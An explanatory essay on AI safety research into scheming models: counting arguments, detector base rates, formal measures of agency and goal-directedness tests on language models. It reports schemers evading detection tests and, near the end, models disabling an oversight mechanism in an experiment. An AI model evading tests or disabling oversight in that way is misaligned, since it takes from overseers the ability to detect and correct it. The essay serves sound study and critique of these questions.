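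### Counting functions and measuring weights

In the discussion of the essay, Hubinger and others replied that a sound counting argument doesn't treat all functions as equally likely. Training sets a network's weights, and many settings of those weights can compute the same function.

A very small network shows the difference. It receives two numbers, x and z, and outputs

x + (a × b × c) × z

where a, b and c are its weights, and each can be −1, 0 or 1. In training z is always 0, so every setting of the weights gives the same output, x. After training z can be anything, and the engineers want the network to ignore it.

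The network can compute only three functions: x, x + z and x − z. Only x is right, so counting functions gives a 33 percent chance of the right one. But the weights have 27 possible settings. In 19 of them, at least one weight is zero, so the product of the weights is zero and the network computes x. Four of the others give x + z and four give x − z. If training were equally likely to end at any setting, the chance of the right function would be 19 in 27, or 70 percent.

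Real weights vary almost continuously, so we measure the volume that settings occupy instead of counting them. Let a, b and c each take any value between −1 and 1, and say that the network ignores z if the multiplier (a × b × c) lies between −0.1 and 0.1. That interval is a tenth of the multiplier's possible range, but the settings that produce it fill 60 percent of the volume of weights.

This explains how people can use the same sort of argument to predict that networks generalise. A simple function fixes few of the weights and leaves the rest free, so it tends to occupy more volume. But a function's volume doesn't depend on whether engineers want it. If they had wanted x + z, the chance of getting it would have been only 4 in 27.

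Hubinger thinks simplicity favours schemers for this reason. He imagines a model made up of a picture of the world, a procedure for finding good plans, and an objective. Every capable model needs the first two, so he compares only the objectives. An honest model has to contain a full specification of what its makers want, or at least a reliable pointer to it, while a schemer needs only the simplest possible long-term goal. Suppose, for illustration, that the first takes 60 bits and the second takes 20. The schemer then has 40 more bits free. Each free bit doubles the number of possible settings, so 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as many settings produce the schemer as the honest model.

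Carlsmith expects the actual saving in bits to be small. Both schemers and honest models need detailed concepts of honesty, reward and human values to do their work, so an honest model's objective only has to point to a concept the model already has. If that takes 5 extra bits, the factor is 32.

Schemers also have a disadvantage, because a schemer has to work out that doing a task serves its distant goal before it starts, while an honest model can just do the task. Hubinger accepts that this makes schemers slower, and Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs any benefit from simpler goals.

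Training could select against schemers that perform only slightly worse than other models, even if schemer-like goals are far more numerous. Carlsmith supposes that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and that each step of gradient descent can rule out half of the goals that remain. A hundred steps are then enough to cancel the schemers' numerical advantage, and a large training run may take more than a million. But this works only if schemers earn at least slightly less reward or training disfavors them in some other way.

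All these calculations assume that a model has a distinct goal to count. Carlsmith contrasts this "clean" arrangement, in which one could swap the goal without changing the rest of the model, with a "messy" one, in which goals, habits and skills are tangled together. He imagines two applicants for a job on a factory farm, one who loves the work and an animal lover who plans to give the wages to animal charities. Even with full effort, the animal lover will probably do the job worse, because compassion will interfere with the work. If models are messy, a schemer may not be able to match an honest model's performance, and training could then distinguish the two.

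### A measure that experiments can check

Weighting by functions, by volume or by simplicity gives different answers, and physicists face the same difficulty in assigning probabilities to the constants. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates it with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a straight line across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "at random" means. It is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

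One reader of the post objected that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of the possibilities on almost any measure not tailored to favour them. The reply was that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. This example shows that selection can make a rare possibility likely, but not that training selects for friendly goals as reliably as evolution selects for legs.

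With neural networks, however, we know what determines the probabilities. Engineers choose the distribution of the starting weights and the rule for changing them, and they can run the process again, which physicists can't do with universes. Hubinger describes experiments by Mingard and colleagues, who compared how often gradient descent arrives at a particular function with how often random starting weights that fit the data compute the same function. The two probabilities were broadly similar. If that holds for large models, volume under the starting distribution reasonably approximates the probability that training will produce a given function, and experiments support using it.

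Repeated training runs don't always produce similar results, though. Hubinger also cites a study in which researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT many times on the same data. Some of the resulting models did equally well on new kinds of problems, and others did very differently. When results vary like this, researchers need many runs to estimate how often a trait occurs.

Anyone counting the networks that have a trait also needs a way to recognise it. It is easy to check whether a network adds correctly, but a schemer behaves like an honest model throughout training, so any count of schemers depends on a test that can give wrong results.

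### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a test catches 95 percent of the models that have a hidden goal and wrongly flags 5 percent of those that don't. If 1 model in 100 has such a goal, then among 10,000 models there are 100 with one and 9,900 without. The test flags 95 of the first group and 495 of the second. The probability that a flagged model has a hidden goal is

95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16 percent

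Suppose a test flags 95 percent of models that have a hidden goal and 5 percent of those that don't. If only 1 model in 1,000 has a hidden goal, testing 100,000 models would produce, on average, 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2 percent of alarms would be correct.

The dispute over counting therefore affects how people should interpret a test result. After the same alarm, someone who starts from Carlsmith's 25 percent should be 86 percent confident that the alarm is correct, while someone who starts from Belrose and Pope's 0.1 percent should still think it is probably false. A second alarm would raise the 16 percent to 78 percent, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. If a harmless quirk of the model set off the first test, it may well set off a similar one.

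A clean result would lower Carlsmith's 25 percent estimate to just under 2 percent if the test really catches 95 percent of schemers. But schemers have a reason to evade the test. If it flags only 5 percent of them, the same rate as for honest models, then neither a flag nor a clean result is evidence about whether a model is scheming.

### Which models to count

A base rate depends on the group of cases used to calculate it, called the reference class. "All neural networks" is a poor reference class for a question about scheming, because most networks represent nothing about their own training and so could not scheme. Hubinger said in 2022 that the language models of the time didn't seem to have the necessary awareness. Even if none of those models schemed, that would tell us very little about later models that do have it. The most useful class would contain models with similar abilities,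 situational awareness and training, but requiring a closer match leaves fewer models to count.

Small differences in training can change which goal a network learns. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Nobody had planted that goal, and the network wasn't scheming. One participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay points out that moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. The rate of unintended goals measured in the original game would therefore have been badly wrong for the modified one.

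Models that share an ancestor also provide less evidence than the same number of independent models. Developers often make many models by further training a single base model, and all of them may inherit a trait of the base. Suppose researchers inspect 100 models with a perfect test and find no schemers. If the models were independent, a true rate of scheming above 3 percent would produce this result less than one time in 20. But if the models came from ten base models, and each inherited the trait or its absence, the researchers would have made only ten observations. By the same standard, the true rate could then be as high as 26 percent. The BERT results suggest that inheritance is only partial, since models with the same ancestor generalised differently, so the actual limit would probably be between 3 and 26 percent.

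Researchers can also deliberately build models with the trait, called model organisms after the laboratory animals that biologists study. Because they know which models have a planted goal, they can measure how often a test finds it. But they also choose how many of the models have one. If half do, 95 percent of the alarms from the test above will be right, a figure that doesn't apply where hidden goals are rare. The test may also find a smaller share of goals that arose by themselves, since those could be harder to find than planted ones.

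Deliberately building a network that generalizes badly proves that such a network exists, but not that training is likely to find it. In an experiment on overfitting, Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss function that rewarded networks for doing badly on data outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones, and their weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds. Belrose and Pope report that in one such comparison, ordinary training passed among these bad networks but ended at a network that was right on 98.5 percent of new examples.

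## Measures of agency that compare rival explanations

To count the trained models that pursue goals, we need a way to recognise one. Several researchers have based tests on Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain the same system from different "stances" and should choose the one that predicts it best. From the physical stance, we predict what a system will do using the laws of physics and its physical make-up. From the design stance, we expect it to do what its makers designed it to do. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and expect it to act on its beliefs and desires.

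*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the path of a falling stone, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would still leave us to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a network that plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

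### The probability that something is an agent

Orseau and colleagues make this comparison with Bayes' theorem. In their terms, a device is a rule that goes directly from inputs to outputs, and an agent is a goal together with the actions that would best achieve it. Neither class predicts anything definite until someone lists its members, which was also the trouble with "chance" and "design". The researchers therefore list the members, give each one a prior probability, and average their likelihoods to get a single likelihood L for each class. They give the two classes equal priors, so

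P(agent, given the behaviour) = L(agent) / [L(agent) + L(device)]

They tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, each move depends only on its previous move and on what is in the cell ahead. That makes 24 possible situations with four moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, rules with no randomness in them. The class also includes rules that are partly random. Averaging over all of them gives the next move a probability of

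(times it has made this move in this situation + 1) / (times it has been in this situation + 4)

In a new situation, every move has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle goes right, the probability that it will go right next time is 2/5. If it goes right again, the probability rises to 3/6, so a triangle that reacts consistently soon becomes predictable.

If the triangle is an agent, it is heading for one of the balloons, and each balloon has a prior of 1/4. It makes mistakes at some unknown rate, and every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally probable in advance. Averaged over these rates, the probability of T good moves in a row is 1/(T + 1). This probability halves each time two moves are equally good.

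Suppose the triangle reaches the magenta balloon in 19 moves without a mistake, and that at ten of them two directions were equally good. Ignoring the small contributions from the other balloons, the likelihood is

1/4 × 1/20 × 1/2¹⁰ = 1/81,920

Orseau and colleagues report that a triangle's path straight to the magenta balloon had a likelihood of about 1 in 82,000 if the triangle was an agent and about 1 in 77 million if it was a device. The path was therefore about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device. With equal priors, the probability that the triangle was an agent is 99.9 percent. If only one such triangle in a thousand were an agent, that probability would be just under 50 percent.

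Poor performance can also be evidence of a goal. Another triangle took 66 moves to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and its path was about 98,000 times as probable for an agent as for a device. The path of a triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps was hundreds of millions of times as probable for a device as for an agent.

One result depended heavily on whether the researchers allowed agents to change goals. A triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. If agents had to keep a single goal, this path was about a trillion times as probable for a device as for an agent. If they could occasionally change goals, it was about 700 trillion times as probable for an agent as for a device.

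The method also has to choose one of its two classes even when neither fits well. For a triangle that made 100 random moves, it put the probability that the triangle was a device at 92 percent. But that path is about 20 times as likely if every move had a probability of 1/4 as it is under the device class. As with Dembski's urns, the better of the two explanations compared is still worse than one that was left out.

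Orseau and colleagues also consider letting a device be any computer program, with shorter programs more probable. Every agent would then also be a device, because a program can be a planner with a goal written into it. However long the observer watched, the agent class could beat the device class only by a fixed amount, set by the length of the planner's description. They suggest keeping the classes apart by penalising slow programs. That could make devices so improbable that everything looks like an agent, so they also suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals. These adjustments are sensible, but they show how much the answer can depend on the priors.

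### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau's test considers only what a system actually does. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does what an agent would do if it wanted to stop the water. The paper adds that the test can't work well for a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because there is too little behaviour for a goal to explain. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues instead define agents as systems that would change their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

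They illustrate the test with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its probability of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters move the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1. The two figures swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should choose left. They also swap if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. A mouse that changes its choice in both cases is adapting to the effects of its actions. The experimenters must give it a chance to learn about each change, for example by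 repeating the trial many times.

Further interventions can separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenters stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. The experimenters can also make the mouse's choice affect nothing. If its behaviour still changes whenever they move the cheese, it must be changing for some reason other than to get the cheese.

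A thermostat fails the test because, if someone altered the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. However, designers who knew about the alteration would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

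They treat trained networks the same way. A network trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape its behaviour, generally keeps acting as before if the effects of its actions change after training. Retraining it in the changed environment would produce a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent, although the finished network generally does not. The same reasoning applies to gradient descent on the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues. If the labels came from a version of chess in which the aim was to get checkmated, training would produce a network that played to lose, but the existing network would continue to play ordinary chess. The definition thus attributes much of the goal-directedness to the network's maker, as Paley did with the watch.

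But a system doesn't need new weights or new code to adapt. Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two perfect players of tic-tac-toe. One reads the rules and searches the possible continuations for the best move, and the other looks up each move in a table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, while the table loses to any reasonable opponent. But if the program had the old rules written into its code, it would lose as well, even though it searches. Failing the intervention test is therefore weak evidence against inner search unless we know the system could have found out about the change.

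Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the agents and their goals under certain assumptions, including that the agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenters can alter how each variable depends on the others. One of the assumptions fails if a person and a robot share a goal, and the procedure then counts them as a single agent.

The result also depends on which variables the experimenters include. If they left out the cheese, the mouse's position would appear to be its goal. Kenton and colleagues show why this matters with a common reinforcement learning design, in which a "critic" estimates the reward for each action and an "actor" acts on those estimates. A diagram in which only the critic is an agent, which seems reasonable, implies that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings. Their procedure finds two agents, and a less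 detailed description of the same system contains one agent that does try to influence its surroundings.

### How much a goal improves prediction

MacDermott and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no answer with a measure of degree. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is based on how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

To use it, we need to know what a goal predicts for a system that pursues it imperfectly. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, because this adds the fewest assumptions. For a single decision, such a policy chooses action a with probability

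P(a) = e^(β·U(a)) / [sum of e^(β·U(b)) over all available actions b]

U(a) is the expected utility of the action, and β measures how strongly utility affects the choice. If β is zero the choice is random, and as β grows the policy almost always chooses the best action. With n actions available, the measure is

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln P(a) − ln(1/n)]

The average is over the actions the system actually takes. For a series of decisions, one adds up the terms for each decision, using policies that account for later choices.

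Suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best prediction comes from β = ln 2, which gives the two actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln(1/2) ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. Each score is the average logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so scores add up over independent choices. A typical record of 100 choices by the first mouse is more than 200 million times as probable under the goal hypothesis as under the random one.

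A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give this mouse a negative score. They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect.

When the goal is unknown, the observer chooses which variables it might concern and takes the highest score that any utility function of those variables achieves. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse can only prefer getting it, prefer not getting it, or not care. In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it by gradient ascent, which can miss the best-fitting function. The observer should leave the system's own actions out of the variables. Otherwise any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, which was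 Shah's objection to coherence arguments.

One test of the measure used a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid beside a cliff while the wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. With one goal square, the best policy scored 37.8 for the true reward. With three, it scored 16.8, because more policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. But when the algorithm searched for the best-fitting goal, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted a narrower goal than the one it had optimized. The gap was larger for an agent that followed the best policy but chose at random a tenth of the time, which scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best-fitting goal. A high score can therefore be good evidence that an agent isn't choosing at random, even when the best-fitting goal is the wrong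 one.

MEG can also fail to distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices are connected to a target only through some intermediate state, the agent scores at least as highly for that state as for the target. An agent with a goal for next week must then also appear goal-directed towards tomorrow's state. Evaluators can therefore look for signs of the longer-term goal without waiting a week, but they would need an intervention like those of Kenton and colleagues to tell the two goals apart.

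### A wasp in sugar water

The online post *Goal-directedness* shows that comparing goals by how well they predict behaviour can confuse wanting something with being good at getting it. Its example is a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water and can't get out. We would naturally say the wasp wanted the sugar, but an ideal sugar collector would not get caught, whereas the hypothesis that the wasp wants to be in the trap predicts exactly what it does. Similarly, a chess player who usually loses to a stronger opponent may look like someone trying to lose.

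MEG's allowance for mistakes does not help here. Suppose wasps can choose between a flower and the trap, and we measure utility by the sugar they bring home. A wasp that always chooses the trap gets the maximum score with a negative β, as though it were trying to bring home as little sugar as possible.

The post proposes adding the wasp's limitations to the explanation. An agent may reason badly, know too little, or have false beliefs about how the world works. For example, an animal may be unable to tell sweet berries, worth +2, from poisonous ones, worth −100. If more than about one berry in fifty is poisonous, the animal should avoid them all. An observer who can tell the berries apart will think the animal is irrational, though it is doing the best it can. Similarly, a wasp that wants sugar and does not foresee the trap should fly straight in.

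Allowing the agent to have false beliefs makes the right explanation available, but it also lets in many wrong ones, since almost any behaviour fits almost any goal if we can invent suitable false beliefs. The post therefore penalises an explanation for the complexity of the false beliefs it attributes to the agent. A better test would be an experiment with sugar water in an open dish beside an empty trap, where the two theories predict different choices. If each theory gives a 90 percent chance to the choice it predicts, each wasp that goes to the dish favours "wants sugar" by 9 to 1, and five such wasps favour it by 59,049 to 1.

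Few people would bother to do the experiment, because we already know a lot about insects. Natural selection would quickly remove a taste for traps, so that goal has a very low prior. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually guess an animal's drives and then infer its beliefs from its actions, but with a language model we are often unsure of both. One response is to measure a model's beliefs separately and judge its choices by them, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes.

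### What the observer still has to choose

Unlike Dembski's filter, all three measures require the goal hypothesis to predict something, but they compare it with different rivals.

| Measure | Evidence | Rival explanation | Choices left to the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and Devices | One record of behaviour | A class of input-output rules | The possible goals, the possible rules and the priors |
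| Discovering Agents | Changes in behaviour after interventions | A system that doesn't adapt | The variables, and whether to include the process that made the system |
| MEG | How often the system makes each choice | Random choice | The possible goals and the variables they concern |

Only Orseau and colleagues include a base rate, and they set it at one half by convention, without estimating it. Kenton and colleagues deal best with accidental success, because it seldom continues after someone changes the circumstances. MEG still has one of the filter's weaknesses, since it rules out random choice but not habit. A table of perfect tic-tac-toe moves gets the same score as a program that works them out. MEG also has no prior over goals, so adding candidate goals can raise the score but never lower it. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative to restricting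 the variables.

All three also need someone to decide what counts as the system. Rajcic and Søgaard show that this becomes hard when two mice compete for the same cheese. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. A model that treats the rival as part of a fixed environment leaves out this reasoning, and models that include each mouse's reasoning about the other quickly become too large to solve.

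### Whether agency depends on the observer

If every measure requires such choices, there may be no fact about whether a system is an agent until somebody makes them. Shah gives one reason to suspect this in his "somewhat cynical explanation" of intelligence, which is that we consider something intelligent when we don't know how it achieves its results with the resources it has. People attributed the complexity of living things to intelligent design before anyone understood natural selection. Once they understood it, they could make more detailed predictions, and the complexity no longer seemed to require an intelligent designer. Similarly, someone who can name the day of the week for any date seems less clever after explaining the method.

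Shah distinguishes between assuming a goal because we have no better model and assuming one because it gives accurate predictions in new situations. If agency depended only on the first, a system could stop being an agent just because somebody learned how it works. Programmers know exactly how the searching tic-tac-toe program works, and they can still predict its play very well by assuming it will make the best move.

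Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue more systematically that agency is always relative. An agent, on the definition they adopt, has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these depends on a choice by the observer:

- Someone walking with a stick may or may not include the stick, depending on what they are using it for.
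- Whether a system is the source of an action depends on which causes the observer's model includes, as Kenton and colleagues had acknowledged.
- We can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees.
- A fixed policy that reacts differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the policy itself has to change.

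Abel and colleagues call the set of choices a reference frame and describe the choices as arbitrary. That seems too strong, because they also suggest that one might select frames by how well they predict or explain. By that standard, attributing a goal to the stuck thermostat is pointless, since it adds nothing to the statement that the thermostat is stuck. They acknowledge that they have not yet defined frames mathematically or proved their claim.

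Rajcic and Søgaard support the same conclusion with cases in which MEG gives strange results. If there is no cheese on the grid, or if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy, so one can't tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. MEG gives every mouse a score of zero in these cases. MacDermott and colleagues say we should interpret the score as a measure of how much evidence the behaviour provides. Under that interpretation a zero is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the mouse has no goal.

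Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that networks don't encode goals directly. But testing each network on examples of both tasks would presumably reveal which one it had learned, so the weights would contain that information even though these classifiers failed to extract it.

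### Why a relative measure can still predict

Observers who start from different assumptions can resolve their disagreement by comparing how well they predict behavior. In the case of the triangle that changed goals, an observer who allows only fixed goals concludes that it is a device, and one who allows changing goals concludes that it is an agent. The model with changing goals predicted the triangle's moves far better than either the device models or the fixed-goal models. Observers will likewise agree about what a thermostat does after someone turns the heater into a cooler, even if they disagree about whether to call it an agent.

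*Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents that have to choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task, defends attributing goals to agents because doing so improves prediction. The researchers inferred an agent's goal from the first half of a run and could usually forecast the second half far better than they could without assuming a goal. They make no claim about the agent's mental states. Forecasting is a better test than fitting a goal to a complete record, because a goal invented to match the first half has no special advantage in predicting the second. However, a successful forecast doesn't rule out a persistent habit, which would also carry over from one half to the other.

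In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) responds similarly to the complaint that attributing a goal is only an interpretation, arguing that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit by naming the candidate goals. Clark accepts that such a measure shows only that the behaviour comes close to maximizing some utility function, not that this function is the agent's own. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further and argues that, if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of treating AI systems as intentional agents is good evidence that they are intentional agents. The strength of this evidence must depend on the rival explanations, since assuming that the wasp wanted to be in the trap was also useful for predicting its behaviour.

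Other proposals from 2026 try to base agency on a property of the system itself. *A Matter of Time* (2026) defines goal-directedness as the tendency of a self-maintaining system to preserve or restore the conditions it needs to survive. A bacterium's goals then come from its own precarious existence, whereas a designer or observer assigns a machine's goal. This definition explains why the wasp is interested in sugar and not in traps, but it would exclude a chess program, however skilfully the program pursued a win. *Active Inference* (2026) requires an agent's beliefs and desires to cause its actions, and proposes studying those beliefs and desires through the agent's model of the world.

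*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that inferring agency only from behaviour in effect defines agency as behaviour, even though behaviour can easily mislead us about what is happening inside a system. It proposes a necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, condition for agency based on how a system processes information internally. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the subject, lists precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" among the things the field still needs. It notes that researchers can meanwhile track agency without defining either word, by measuring how difficult a task an AI system completes about half the time.

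## Testing language models for goals by their behaviour

A language model may fail a task because it lacks the skill, or because it does not use the skill it has. Most measures of goal-directedness give a low score in both cases. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) instead compare a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow. They define its goal-directedness towards a given goal as

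(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of ability − random performance)

A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than random choice scores 0. A score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated the model's abilities.

One test uses Blocksworld, a text-based simulation in which a model measures and stacks blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model has three to five blocks and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Each measurement has a random error, typically about 10 percent of the block's height, and the model is told that it can measure a block repeatedly. With one measurement of each, an 8-centimetre block appears taller than a 9-centimetre block about one time in five. Averaging ten measurements of each reduces that to about 1 in 230.

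To find out how well a model can measure, Everitt and colleagues had it estimate block heights as a separate task and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added recorded errors to the true heights and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers is what the model should achieve if it uses its full ability.

Suppose the blocks are 6, 7, 8 and 9 centimetres high. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the tallest possible tower is 17. If a model's measuring ability would allow an average of 16.8 but it achieves 15.9, it gains 0.9 of a possible 1.8 centimetres over random choice and scores 0.5. A model that measures less accurately, and could average only 15.9, scores 1 for the same result because it uses all of its ability.

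Another task gives the heights and asks for two towers as close in height as possible. A harder version also requires building them, while one action in five goes wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt the work. The last task combines all of this with measuring the heights.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short of 1, the score for full use of their abilities, when they had to measure. Most of the others did not use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really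 go for it", but still did much less well than it could have.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. But a low score may not show a lack of will. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, as Everitt and colleagues point out, and such a model could be pursuing brevity very effectively. The method also assumes that models try harder on the small tasks than on the large ones. If a model held back on both, the researchers would underestimate its ability and give it too high a score.

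### Reading a model's map of its surroundings

A model that has a goal can also fail to reach it because it is wrong about its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to distinguish this kind of failure from the lack of a goal. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, try to reach a goal square in grids of 7 to 15 squares a side, which ranged from having no inner walls to being complete mazes. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one step at a time.

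The model's moves got worse as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model was not relying on habits that suited particular layouts. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that it had learned from games to associate keys with progress. This habit competed with the goal in the prompt, and the test with the door could not have revealed it because the model needed the key there.

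The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. The better kind of probe identified about 70 percent of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions but was poor at locating walls.

The researchers then judged each move by this reconstructed map. On average, 82.5 percent of all moves were the best available on the map, as were 58 percent of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid. They conclude that many failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

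The 58 percent figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to the goal. Many mistakes would therefore count as correct moves even on a map with the goal in the wrong place. The figure was indeed highest, at 88 percent, in grids with few walls, and lowest, at 37 percent, in full mazes, where usually only one move is right. The moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the map, at about 87 percent. The researchers attribute this to reducing a blurred position to a single square.

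A different probe predicted the model's next moves. Just before the model answered, the probe predicted the first move correctly 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Before the model had reasoned about the grid, the probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about a route.

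It is less clear whether the model uses the map. The researchers replaced some of its activations with ones from a grid in which the goal or the model was in a different place. If the map guides the model's moves, they should then change. They changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. That is close to showing the model a different grid or giving it a different answer. The behaviour and the probes are consistent with a model that uses a rough map to head for a goal, but the interventions have not confirmed this.

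### The lesson of the talking apes

The grid without a door is a control, a version of the test that differs only in the feature under study. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, argues that studies of AI scheming too often lack controls. It uses "scheming" more broadly than Carlsmith does, to mean covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. It compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

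A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Admirers took this for a new compound word, but she may simply have named the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had also hoped to talk with apes, recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers. He found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the right signs. One of Nim's sequences ran to 16 signs, almost all of them repetitions of "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". An animal signing more or less at random until it got the orange would have done the same.

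Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on striking anecdotes in the study of AI. In one experiment they review, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", let it discover that its developers wanted something else, and gave it a chance to disable an oversight mechanism. Models sometimes disabled it. They may have been pursuing a goal of their own or following an emphatic instruction. Running the same scenario without the instruction would help distinguish these explanations.

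They also object to mentalistic language. The researchers who ran that experiment wrote that the transcripts made it clear that models "understand that they are scheming". But a model's written reasoning is an imperfect record of how it reached its answer. When other researchers gave models hints that changed their answers, the hint appeared in the written reasoning only 20 to 30 percent of the time. Describing a model as plotting also assumes the explanation that the experiment was supposed to test.

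These criticisms are sound, but a single well-documented case can still show that a model is capable of deception. It can't show how often the model deceives unprompted, which Summerfield and colleagues call its propensity. The comparison with apes is also limited, because it made no practical difference whether Nim really meant his signs, whereas a model that disables its oversight does so with real consequences even if it was only following instructions. The explanation still matters because it helps predict where the behaviour will occur next.

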